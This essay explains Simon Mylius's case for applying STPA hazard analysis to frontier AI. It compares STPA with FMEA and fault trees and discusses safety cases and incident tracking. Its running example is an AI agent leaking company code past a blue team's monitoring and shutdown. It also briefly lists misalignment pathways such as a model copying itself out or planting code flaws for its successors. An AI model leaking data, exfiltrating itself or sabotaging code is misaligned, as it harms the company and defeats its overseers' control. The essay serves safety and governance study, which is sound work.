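# Simon Mylius's case for using established safety-engineering methods in AI governance

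## What Mylius argues and where the argument comes from

Simon Mylius is a chartered engineer who works on AI governance. He argues that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) should look for dangers by a systematic method, as makers of aircraft and cars do, and should publish which method they use. He prefers Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which a team at MIT devised for aerospace. Analysts using STPA look for danger in how people, organisations and machines control one another. His main text is *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the product of a winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

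Before the fellowship, Mylius spent 13 years integrating safety-critical systems for hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Simon Mylius*, he describes the tools used in that work as "mature and proven, yet largely absent from frontier AI development", and counts adapting them to AI among the most useful things safety engineers could do. He has since joined MIT FutureTech, a research group, where he manages the work on AI incidents, according to the group's *Simon Mylius* page. He has also founded a company, Arcola AI, to track such incidents as they happen. Because he used these methods for a living, he knows how much work they take in practice, but he also has reason to favor them.

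### Hazards, losses and safety cases

In safety engineering, "loss" and "hazard" have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the owner of a hydrogen car burning to death. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. If the car is parked in a closed garage, hydrogen collecting under the roof is a hazard even if it never catches fire, because engineers assume that someone will eventually flip a light switch and create a spark. The carmaker can do something about the hydrogen, but not much about sparks in other people's garages.

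A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use, in this example parking indoors. The evidence might include leak tests and a sensor that closes the tank. Mylius avoids the word "accident" because he wants the same vocabulary to cover deliberate misuse.

AI developers publish policies called safety frameworks, which state which model capabilities trigger which protective measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, calls for filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security against model theft if a model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, counts twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies show which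 capabilities worry a company, but it is harder to tell how the company came to worry about those and not others. Mylius addresses this problem.

### The argument

Mylius starts from the safety case, which divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims, each about one risk, and gives evidence for each. In the garage example, the carmaker's engineers might list leaks from the tank and leaks from the fuel line, and show that both almost never happen. But hydrogen tanks also have a relief valve that vents gas on purpose when the tank overheats. If nobody put the valve on the list, even excellent evidence about the leaks doesn't show that the car is safe indoors. In a short talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025), Mylius raised the problem of how the builder of a safety case can be very confident that "everything important has been covered".

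He then looked at what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published about finding risks. He found unstructured processes, such as "workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting", but no systematic method. He doesn't object to using experts, and STPA depends on them too. But the general risk-management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) call for systematic identification of risks, and a workshop leaves little record of what the participants did and did not consider.

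Mylius then argues that without a systematic method, it is "impossible to achieve a high level of assurance" in a safety case. Later in the same paper, answering the objection that existing processes may be good enough, he says only that checking their completeness is "challenging". This weaker claim is much easier to defend, because good experts might well think of everything but be unable to show that they did. A systematic method doesn't prove completeness either, since the analysts can leave somebody out of their diagram, but a reviewer can at least go through the record and find the gap.

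Mylius argues that a better list of what could go wrong would improve an ordinary risk assessment as well as a high-assurance safety case. This seems right, and it means his argument would still apply if nobody wrote high-assurance safety cases for AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted roughly that outcome in January 2025, because he expected companies to struggle to achieve enough security and to rule out scheming by their models. Mylius doesn't dispute the prediction.

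The remaining premise is that suitable methods are already available. Engineers use STPA in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry, including for autonomous vehicles. This is decent evidence that ordinary engineering teams can carry it out and find it worthwhile, but weaker evidence about how many hazards they miss. From these premises, Mylius concludes that developers should publish the method they use to find hazards and, if they have none, try STPA.

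### Do developers now describe a method?

Mylius was writing about frameworks from 2024 and early 2025, which the companies have since rewritten, and some of the new wording weakens his case. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its risk assessments include "systematic risk identification". In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI reports "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks and working out how they might materialise.

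There is little detail behind these phrases. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says it considers a wide range of risks, drawing on internal taxonomies, its own expertise and outside research. A taxonomy at least provides a checklist, which a workshop does not, but the company gives no procedure for working through it. OpenAI lists whom it consults (academics, industry bodies, governments) but does not name its structured processes. It mentions general standards such as ISO 42001 as an influence, but ISO 42001 is a framework for risk management, an organisation's continuing process for handling all its risks. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes this from risk assessment, the systematic work of identifying and evaluating the risks of a particular system, and notes that people often conflate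 the two.

Anthropic has gone furthest in showing its reasoning. The version of its policy effective from July 2026 requires it to publish regular Risk Reports that state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. In-house experts carry out the assessments. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Developers use such criteria to choose among dangers that somebody has already thought of, while Mylius is asking how those dangers are identified in the first place.

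The three companies don't even list the same risks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers sabotage by AI models, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. Anthropic says it focuses on a few especially salient catastrophic risks and deals with others elsewhere. In August it again left cyber risks out of the core list. Zvi Mowshowitz called the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, though he granted that there is an argument for it.

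The August report also contains what looks like the best illustration of Mylius's point, though he had no part in it. As the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs it, Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models into three parts. In simplified notation:

$$H = H_{\text{listed}} + H_{\text{unlisted}} + H_{\text{engineered}}$$

The first term is harm that nobody intended and that occurs through one of eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code for its successors to use. The second is unintended harm by any other route. The third is harm from misalignment that somebody built in deliberately. Most of the report's argument about misalignment concerns the first term. For the second, Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. The post's author finds this unsatisfying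 because the argument seems to be only that the company tried hard to think of pathways and arrived at these eight.

They are, in substance, the same eight as in February. The February list may have been a good one, or nobody may have searched again from scratch. An outsider can't tell which without a published method. The question also matters more as other evidence weakens. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident than before in an assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability. When tests can't detect those gains, more of the case has to rest on reasoning about how harm could occur.

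So the complaint still holds, but more narrowly. The developers' published processes now have some structure, but the parts of these three frameworks that deal with identifying risks contain no named procedure that an outsider could repeat or check.

The argument still has a gap. Mylius is careful to write that developers do not *describe* a method. A company might have a good one and keep it private, in which case its own staff could have high confidence in its safety cases. Public documents can't rule this out. Whether the method is missing or just undisclosed matters less to regulators and everyone else outside the company, because they can't place much confidence in a list without knowing how the company made it.

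### What he asks developers to do

This is why the request to publish comes first. A developer would describe or cite its hazard analysis method in its safety framework, and third parties would then have more information for judging its claims about risk. This would take little work, because a company that already has a method would only have to write it down.

For a company without one, Mylius proposes a small trial. The company would pick one threat model, an account of how serious harm could happen, and assign one or two people to it. Someone with a background in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. The analysts would interview people who know the system and its deployment, model who and what controls what, and use that model to work out how commands could become unsafe and why. They would then compare their findings with the risks the company had already identified using its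 current techniques. If they found anything new, the company would assess its impact, design protections and repeat the analysis to see whether the protections worked. It would track the cost throughout and, at the end, weigh it against the number of new scenarios and the severity of the losses they could cause.

Google has done something similar on the reliability of its online services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Google says they found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is Google's own judgement in hindsight, and it concerns ordinary software.

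The proposed trial has a weakness as a test of STPA, because two capable people who spend several months thinking about one threat will probably find something new whatever method they use. To learn whether STPA is responsible for the findings, the company would need a second pair to spend the same hours using a different method, or none. Mylius gives a reason to want this comparison when he accepts that other systematic approaches might arrive at similar findings. The case for using some systematic method is therefore much stronger than the case for using STPA specifically.

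Mylius offers STPA as a complement to capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, or as a check on their coverage. He thinks a developer that has already identified a few hazards of particular concern should concentrate on preventing those before attempting full coverage. He considers it too early to standardise how STPA is applied to frontier AI. He demonstrated STPA on a published sketch of a deployment, in which an AI agent working inside a company might leak the company's code. He says a trial on a real system, with information from its developers, would be especially valuable.

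That demonstration also shows a limit of STPA that Mylius emphasizes less. It starts from 18 hazards, which he assumes an earlier round of threat modelling has supplied. STPA then searches systematically for the ways each hazard could come about. If the threat modellers overlooked a hazard, the later steps may not find it, though Mylius expects the analysis to turn up new threats sometimes. Starting with losses helps, because a handful of unacceptable outcomes is easier to check for omissions than a long list of dangers. Even so, the method looks strongest at finding the causes of a known hazard, and a company that adopted it would still have to defend its list of hazards.

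### Earlier advocates

Mylius was not the first to bring these ideas to AI, as he acknowledges. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe drew lessons for AI from the work of Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, including that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe. Dobbe listed STPA among the remedies. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and Mylius cites them as having argued for STPA. Khlaaf argued the same year that techniques designed for random hardware faults do not suit AI, and that methods such as STPA or safety cases are also needed to deal with behaviour that emerges from interacting parts. Her main proposal, though, was to define the conditions under which a system is meant to operate and then assess risk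 for each intended use. In 2024 Rismani and colleagues published case studies that, by Mylius's account, applied STPA to narrow AI systems.

Mylius's contribution was mostly practical. He applied every stage of STPA to a frontier AI scenario in which an agent of unknown trustworthiness does research inside the company that built it. He also explained how STPA's results could inform each of the processes that developers already describe in their safety frameworks, from capability thresholds to external scrutiny, and he proposed a first step for companies that two people could carry out. Others have begun to draw on his experience. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, thanks him for sharing what he learned from applying the method.

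## How STPA finds hazards, compared with FMEA and fault trees

In the deployment that Mylius analysed, an AI agent runs experiments inside an AI company and can read the company's confidential code. A blue team maintains the agent's safeguards and can shut the deployment down. Suppose the team notices that the agent has started sending code to someone outside the company. The monitoring and the off switch both work, but the research is urgent, so the team lets the agent finish its task under closer watch, and the code gets out.

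The late shutdown can happen without any equipment breaking, which makes it a useful case for comparing methods. Mylius contrasts STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), root cause analysis, and hazard and operability studies. He doesn't discuss fault tree analysis, although Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, name it and FMEA as the two techniques safety analysts use most.

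### The four stages of STPA

An analyst using STPA starts with losses and hazards. Mylius lists six losses for the company, including fines, a damaged reputation and lost research productivity, and then follows one of them, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. He connects this loss to the hazard that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, that the agent must not transmit sensitive data. In the rest of the analysis, the analyst looks for ways the company could fail to enforce that constraint.

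The second stage is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each process and what feedback they receive. Any person, program or AI model that gives commands appears in it as a controller. For the late shutdown, the relevant parts are the blue team's command to stop the deployment and the information the team uses to decide when to give it.

In the third stage the analyst takes every command in the diagram and asks the same four questions about it. For the shutdown command, Mylius gets these answers:

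| Could there be a hazard if the team... | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| doesn't give the command? | The team leaves the agent running during a leak |
| gives the command? | The team shuts the agent down when nothing has leaked |
| gives it at the wrong time? | The team shuts the agent down too long after an attempted leak |
| applies it for the wrong duration? | The team keeps the agent off after it has dealt with the problem |

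Two of these would mainly lose the company research time. The delayed shutdown is more serious, and Mylius links it to 12 of his 18 hazards. At this stage the analyst doesn't ask why the team would be late, or whether a safeguard already prevents the delay. This makes sense because an analyst who crossed out everything a safeguard appeared to cover would be trusting the assumptions the analysis is supposed to check.

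In the fourth stage, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action could occur. In Mylius's scenario, the company's commercial goals conflict with its security rules, and security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist. The blue team also wrongly believes that finishing the task with increased monitoring will be enough to stop the leak. In STPA, this is a flaw in the team's process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. The decision-makers also underestimate the harm from a leak relative to the harm from a delay. The company would have to make a change such as letting security staff stop the agent without asking permission, because a spare off switch would not fix these problems. It could then cite that change as evidence in a safety case.

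Writing scenarios depends more on imagination than the earlier stages do, but there is some structure here too. John Thomas of MIT, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, sorts scenarios by where the loop of commands and feedback goes wrong. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop run by MIT and Google, taught this scheme to engineers. For the late shutdown it would give four kinds of story:

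- The team has accurate information about the leak and still holds off.
- The information is missing, late or wrong.
- The team gives the order, but it never reaches the deployment.
- The order arrives and the agent keeps running anyway.

Mylius works through only one scenario for this command, and it is of the first kind. A full analysis would cover the other kinds. The workshop's example was an engineer who fails to withdraw a faulty version of some software, and one suggested cause was a culture that values development speed over withdrawing it. Mylius found a similar cause in a quite different system. But Thomas and colleagues label their lists of possible causes as examples from past projects, "not a checklist", so the analyst still has to know how people in the organisation behave.

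### The same case in FMEA

In FMEA, the analyst works upwards from a system's components, listing the ways each one can fail and the causes and effects of each failure. They then rate each failure for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take the shutdown control as the component and "stops the agent too late" as the failure. On scales from 1 to 10, the analyst might rate severity 9, occurrence 3 and detection 4:

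$$9 \times 3 \times 4 = 108$$

A minor but frequent fault could also score 108, as 3 × 9 × 4, so a nuisance and a disaster can get the same score. The occurrence rating is hard to justify too. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but there are no such records for how often a blue team gives in to a research director.

The cause the analyst enters matters more than the score. Someone thinking about equipment would probably write "software bug" or "overloaded server" and recommend a backup. Engineers also apply FMEA to processes, so the analyst could instead list "the blue team decides to stop the agent" as a step, "decides too late" as its failure and commercial pressure as the cause. This row would contain much of what Mylius found, but the analyst must first think to treat a decision as something that can fail. In STPA, the command is already on the diagram, and the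 analyst asks about its timing whether or not they suspect a problem.

### The same case in a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one bad event and works down to its causes. Where several causes lead to an event, an OR gate means any one of them is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile.

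For the late shutdown, let the bad event $T$ be that the agent is still running ten minutes after the team detects a leak. This happens if the off switch fails ($S$) or the team holds off. In this invented example, the team holds off if research leaders press it to continue ($P$) and either security staff lack the authority to overrule them ($A$) or the team believes that closer monitoring is enough ($B$):

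$$T = S \ \text{OR}\ \big(P \ \text{AND}\ (A \ \text{OR}\ B)\big)$$

The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic causes that are enough to produce the event. Here they are $\{S\}$, $\{P, A\}$ and $\{P, B\}$. Unlike the list of causes in Mylius's scenario, the cut sets show that the switch can cause the event by itself and that protecting the team from pressure would eliminate both of the other combinations.

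A fault tree can represent a human delay, but only if the analyst thinks to include it. Otherwise, the tree will contain only the switch and look just as complete.

Engineers also use fault trees to calculate probabilities, but this is difficult for the late shutdown. Suppose the switch fails in 1 case out of 1,000, and $P$, $A$ and $B$ each hold in 1 case out of 10. If the causes are independent, the team holds off with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.019. Adding the probability that the switch fails brings the total probability of a late shutdown to about 2%.

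But these causes are probably not independent. The managers who press for results may be the same people who decide how much authority security staff have, and a team under pressure has a motive to believe that monitoring will be enough. The correct formula uses the probability of $A$ or $B$ given that the pressure exists:

$$\Pr(P \ \text{AND}\ (A \ \text{OR}\ B)) = \Pr(P) \times \Pr(A \ \text{OR}\ B \mid P)$$

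If the last term is 0.8, the total rises to about 8%, four times the first answer, even though the fault tree looks the same. An analyst can put the right figure into the tree, but only after noticing the link and estimating its strength. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) includes independence claims with hidden assumptions among the causes of accidents that STPA is supposed to address. STPA avoids the arithmetic mistake mostly by not calculating probabilities, so a company that wants to know whether its risk is 2% or 8% would have to get the number some other way.

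Engineers can also combine the two approaches. In a mailing-list discussion, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014) recalls that his group analysed the causes at work in the control loops of a pressure vessel, a standard textbook example, and converted the result into a fault tree. He considers their tree obviously more complete than the textbook's. If he's right, much of the benefit comes from thinking about control loops, and engineers can get it without adopting all of STPA.

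### Do analysts find more with STPA?

The Stuttgart experiment compared all three methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had them analyse three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The students had two hours of training before each task and two hours to do it. They had to identify safety requirements, meaning rules the software must follow to avoid hazards.

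| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of all requirements found | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Mean share of requirement types found | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.400 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

With STPA, the groups produced about 36% more requirements than with FMEA, in about 23% more time. They were close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with a longer session.

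This is a good result for STPA, but the measure is weak. The researchers had no independent list of the requirements that a perfect analysis would find. They pooled everything the groups had written down and calculated each method's share of the pool, so a trivial requirement counted as much as a vital one. The three mean shares add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers didn't merge duplicates. If they had, any requirement found with two methods would have counted towards both shares, and the sum would have been higher. So the figures apparently don't show how many of the STPA requirements the other methods missed. The result for types of requirement has a different problem, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their categories partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws.

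There were also only nine reports, three for each method, because each group submitted one joint list per task. The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant, but one unusually thorough session could change a method's three-report average considerably.

Finally, the students were mostly novices at safety analysis. STPA's advantage might be smaller among experienced engineers, who already know many of the things that go wrong with brakes and depend less on the method for ideas. But Thomas and Van Houdt say that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator, which these groups didn't have, so experts might benefit more. We can't tell from this experiment which effect is larger.

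Later comparisons disagree. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared the two methods on a forward collision avoidance system for cars and concluded that they "deliver similar analysis results". The study covers only one system, but it is direct evidence against the idea that FMEA must miss what STPA finds. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA, but compares it with functional hazard analysis rather than FMEA. In functional hazard analysis, engineers examine what happens when each function of a system goes wrong.

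### The evidence from aviation

Aircraft makers normally follow the guidance document ARP 4761, which combines several techniques, including FMEA and fault trees. It contains a worked example about an aircraft's wheel brakes. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) applied STPA to the same brakes in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*. An MIT report on the comparison found that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Fabre (2014) posted the report's conclusion to the mailing list where Ladkin replied.

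Leveson and Thomas wrote the STPA handbook, so they were not neutral, and anyone who reanalyses a published example can see what the first analysts did. Ladkin was wary of generalising from the comparison because critics tend to answer that anyone can improve a technique enough to do better on a chosen example. He also recalled that Daniel Jackson applied a different method to an example from Leveson's own book and found problems that STPA had missed. One of Ladkin's colleagues then tried a third method and found more problems that Jackson had apparently missed. Whoever analyses an example last seems to find something new, so comparisons of this kind are weak evidence for the last method used.

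Ladkin nevertheless agreed with the MIT group that the older methods, as aerospace engineers normally practise them, are inadequate. He pointed to a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that pitched unexpectedly after leaving Perth in 2005 because of a software error that the usual techniques had not identified. But he thought engineers could improve a lot by adding completeness checks to FMEA and fault trees, without learning a new model of accidents.

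The evaluation by Thomas and Van Houdt is better designed because it checked results against real events, which avoids the main weakness of the Stuttgart yardstick. About 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), along with others from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies and NASA, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessment. The organisers then revealed flaws and safety events from actual operation that neither the STPA teams nor the original assessors had known about. The participants found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked.

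The report presents its results mainly as survey answers. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew what those problems were. It would be much more informative to know how many of the hidden flaws the STPA teams found, how many they missed and how many false alarms they raised. Thomas is an STPA developer, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors.

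The aviation industry seems to be adding STPA to its existing methods. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) describes a document for companies that already follow the standard procedures, in which STPA and those procedures "support each other". A frontier AI developer could do the same, for example by using STPA to look for causes of a leak and a fault tree to see which combinations of them are enough to produce one.

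### Google's experience

Mylius's main evidence that STPA is affordable is Google's five-month pilot, which he cites from a 2021 presentation by Falzone and Thomas. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so a developer of the method took part in Google's judgement that STPA would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

One outage shows why STPA appealed to Google's engineers. They explain in a USENIX article that a Google program reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 the program received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and, exactly as designed, calculated a smaller quota. Google had added a delay of several weeks so that somebody could object to a mistaken cut, but nobody was told about this one, and it went ahead and caused a significant outage. The engineers had paid a lot of attention to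 how the program set quotas and much less to the feedback it relied on, which they say is common in the systems they have analysed since.

More recently, Thomas and colleagues reported that they needed only 26 engineer hours to find seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved and was ready to ship. This suggests that the ordinary review had missed a lot, but it doesn't show that FMEA would have missed the same flaws.

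Successful projects are more likely to end up in conference talks, but *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a multi-year, government-funded project that had a talented team of engineers and was still "not producing expected outcomes". The auditors compared the team's work with a 2025 standard that lists the steps and deliverables of a proper STPA. So if a developer only states in its safety framework that it uses STPA, outsiders still won't know whether it did the analysis well.

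### What Mylius's own demonstration shows

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods "may" miss. The demonstration supports this cautious claim and shows that all four stages of the method can be applied to an AI deployment. The late shutdown is a plausible way to lose the code, and a reader can trace it through the unsafe command to the hazard and the loss.

Mylius's analysis doesn't show that STPA works better than FMEA or fault trees. Nobody ran either of those methods on the same deployment. One experienced safety engineer did the work, so it is hard to separate what STPA contributed from what he would have thought of anyway. He focused on one loss and one hazard, and developed scenarios for four unsafe control actions that he chose for illustration. He compared his results with a published sketch of a safety case, which he acknowledges was not intended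 to be exhaustive, so gaps were much easier to find than they would be in a company's finished analysis.

The causes are also hypotheses about an imagined company. Mylius worked from a published description, so he couldn't find out whether security staff at any real developer are able to stop an urgent experiment. An analyst at a developer would have to ask them, and preferably the research leaders too.

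## From a list of hazards to safety cases, incident reports and regulation

An STPA of the leaking agent leaves the company with tables of losses, hazards, unsafe commands and reasons why someone might issue them. Mylius offers a template for turning these tables into a safety case, an argument that the deployment is safe. The template uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, in which a stated argument connects each level of the safety case to the next.

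### A safety case built from STPA

Mylius's template is generic. Applied to the leak, it would run roughly like this:

1. The agent is safe to deploy inside the company for research.
2. This is true because the company has listed the unacceptable losses and prevents each one, including the loss of its code.
3. It prevents that loss by preventing each hazard that could lead to it, such as the agent sending code to outsiders.
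4. Specific control actions prevent the hazard. One is the blue team's shutdown command.
5. The command could be unsafe in certain ways, for instance by coming too late.
6. Certain loss scenarios would make it late, such as research leaders pressing the team to wait.
7. Evidence shows that the company has dealt with each scenario. Security staff might have written authority to stop the agent by themselves, and records of surprise drills in which they did so.

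The template's main practical benefit is traceability. Suppose the company gives the agent an email account. If the safety case is a long prose document, someone has to reread it and guess which parts no longer hold. With the template, the analysts add the account to the control structure, repeat the four questions for the commands it affects, and follow the links up to the claims that depend on them. The company can also use the links to see which claims lose their support when an assumption fails, such as when a drill shows that the blue team always waits for a director's approval. Mylius argues that traceability would be worth having even if a developer's existing list of hazards were already good enough. That seems right for AI systems, which may change every few months.

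He also says the template can build confidence that the safety case hasn't missed any causes. But anything missing from the control structure will also be missing from the safety case. Suppose an outside contractor runs the company's servers, and the contractor's software automatically restarts any program that stops. The blue team shuts the agent down on time, and the software starts it again. If the control structure leaves out the contractor, nobody will have asked the four questions about the restart command. The safety case would still have evidence under every claim, so a reviewer who read only it would find nothing wrong.

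### How much confidence the evidence can give

Even with a complete list, the company needs strong evidence for every item. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which Mylius co-wrote with five others, works out how strong that evidence must be. It uses a fragment of a published argument about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. To meet that deadline, monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within the next five, and the company has to switch the model off within one more.

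Each of these three claims needs evidence and a supporting claim about where the evidence came from. One further claim justifies splitting the seven days in this way. That makes seven things that must all be true. If they are independent and each has probability $p$, then 95% confidence in the whole requires:

$$p^7 = 0.95, \qquad p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

So the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the seven claims' chances of being false and subtracts the total from 1, gives almost the same figure. Unlike the first method, it doesn't have to assume that the claims are independent, though Barrett and colleagues say it does. The chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so connections between the claims can't raise the requirement noticeably above 99.3%. They could lower it, to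 as little as 95% each if the seven claims were always either all true or all false.

Overall confidence falls sharply when the evidence is weaker. Barrett and colleagues used made-up probabilities between 60% and 90% and got 17% by multiplying them and zero by the cautious method. Backup arguments would raise confidence. If two independent arguments each had a 90% chance of being right and either was enough on its own, the combined figure would be 99%.

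The calculation also gives more thorough safety cases lower scores. A safety case with 100 claims would need about 99.95% confidence in each, so an STPA that found many new scenarios would lower the total even though the company now knew more about its system. A short safety case scores well partly because the calculation treats everything left out as certain. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such figures are more useful for comparing options than as a trusted measure of confidence, which seems right.

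The systematic hazard-finding that Mylius argues for may therefore be necessary for high assurance, but it is far from sufficient. To show at the usual 95% confidence level that the blue team acts without delay more than 99.3% of the time, the company would need about 430 drills without a single delay. Even then, the team might behave differently in a real incident, because a drill doesn't put a real research deadline at risk.

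### Deciding which doubts to investigate first

Mylius drafted the parts on how to handle defeaters, but not the probability calculation. Defeaters are specific doubts that would undermine part of a safety case if they proved correct. One of the paper's examples is evidence that decision-makers ignore the shutdown protocol because they are under pressure to keep the system online. This is almost the same as the loss scenario in his STPA demonstration, so critics of a safety case can use STPA to find doubts to raise.

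A developer has to resolve every defeater, but a sensible order could save a lot of work. The method uses four factors. The first is whether the doubt threatens the logic of the argument, and any that do go to the front, along with doubts that could force a major redesign. The other three factors give the remaining doubts a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_P \times \text{probability} + w_I \times \text{impact}}{w_E \times \text{effort}}$$

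Probability is the chance that the doubt is justified. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if someone refuted the doubt, and effort is the work needed to investigate it. A team uses the weights $w$ to set how much each factor matters.

In the worked example, all the weights are 1. The doubt about shutdown pressure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. A doubt about whether new attacks might go unnoticed for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, so the team would investigate that first. Impact hardly affects the scores, which would be 0.81 and 1.25 without it. With these weights, a probable but unimportant doubt could easily rank above an unlikely one that matters a lot. The paper recommends testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, and a team should do that before relying on the ranking.

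Developers may also be bad at finding reasons to doubt their own systems, because they want the safety case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in outside challengers. They cite a missile defence system where external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### Safety cases that become paperwork

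In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people responsible for the case had treated it largely as paperwork because they already assumed the aircraft was safe.

Mylius takes up the review's advice when he answers the objection that STPA involves too much process. He says analysts can keep the work "action-focused" by choosing the losses that matter most, pursuing only the unsafe commands that could lead to them, and feeding the results directly into the safety case. They would still need a detailed control structure. This answers the worry about volume well, but it does less to address the attitude behind the Nimrod failure, since a team already sure its agent is safe can fill in STPA tables as carelessly as any other form. A better test would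 be whether the analysis ever led the company to change or delay something.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York warn of a similar danger in AI, that safety cases for frontier models could become "paper safety". Their main complaint is that these safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous as evidence that a model is safe. Aircraft makers test engines, but an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. The York researchers want AI safety cases to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model, covering choices such as which data to leave out.

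This criticism applies to Mylius's demonstration, which covers only the deployment phase and leaves out the red and blue teams' earlier work. He says engineers can start STPA itself early enough to influence the design, so the criticism applies less to the method.

Feakins and colleagues also support his central point. They say it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify, and ask who should decide. For example, does a model that learns the wrong goal become a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage? Their sample safety case starts with two dangers already prominent in AI safety research, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and arranges evidence under them. It shows how to organise an argument once the hazards have been listed, but not how to find hazards missing from the list.

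### Learning from incidents

Incidents are one way to discover such gaps. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is the counterpart of STPA for investigations, and investigators have applied it to the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. CAST uses the same kind of control structure as STPA, so Mylius expects that a company that has done an STPA could start an investigation quickly. If the code leaked, investigators could look up the shutdown command, see that analysts had predicted a delay, and ask why the protection against it failed.

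Investigators who reuse the diagram could repeat its mistakes. The original analysis left out the contractor who restarts the agent, so the investigation would too. Investigators should therefore start by checking the diagram against what happened.

Mylius also tracks incidents across the AI industry. His AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports in the public AI Incident Database and to rate ten kinds of harm. TIME quotes him explaining that it is very difficult to see patterns across the whole database without a comprehensive structure.

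The ratings are rough. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) reported spot checks suggesting that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He gave no sample size and told readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

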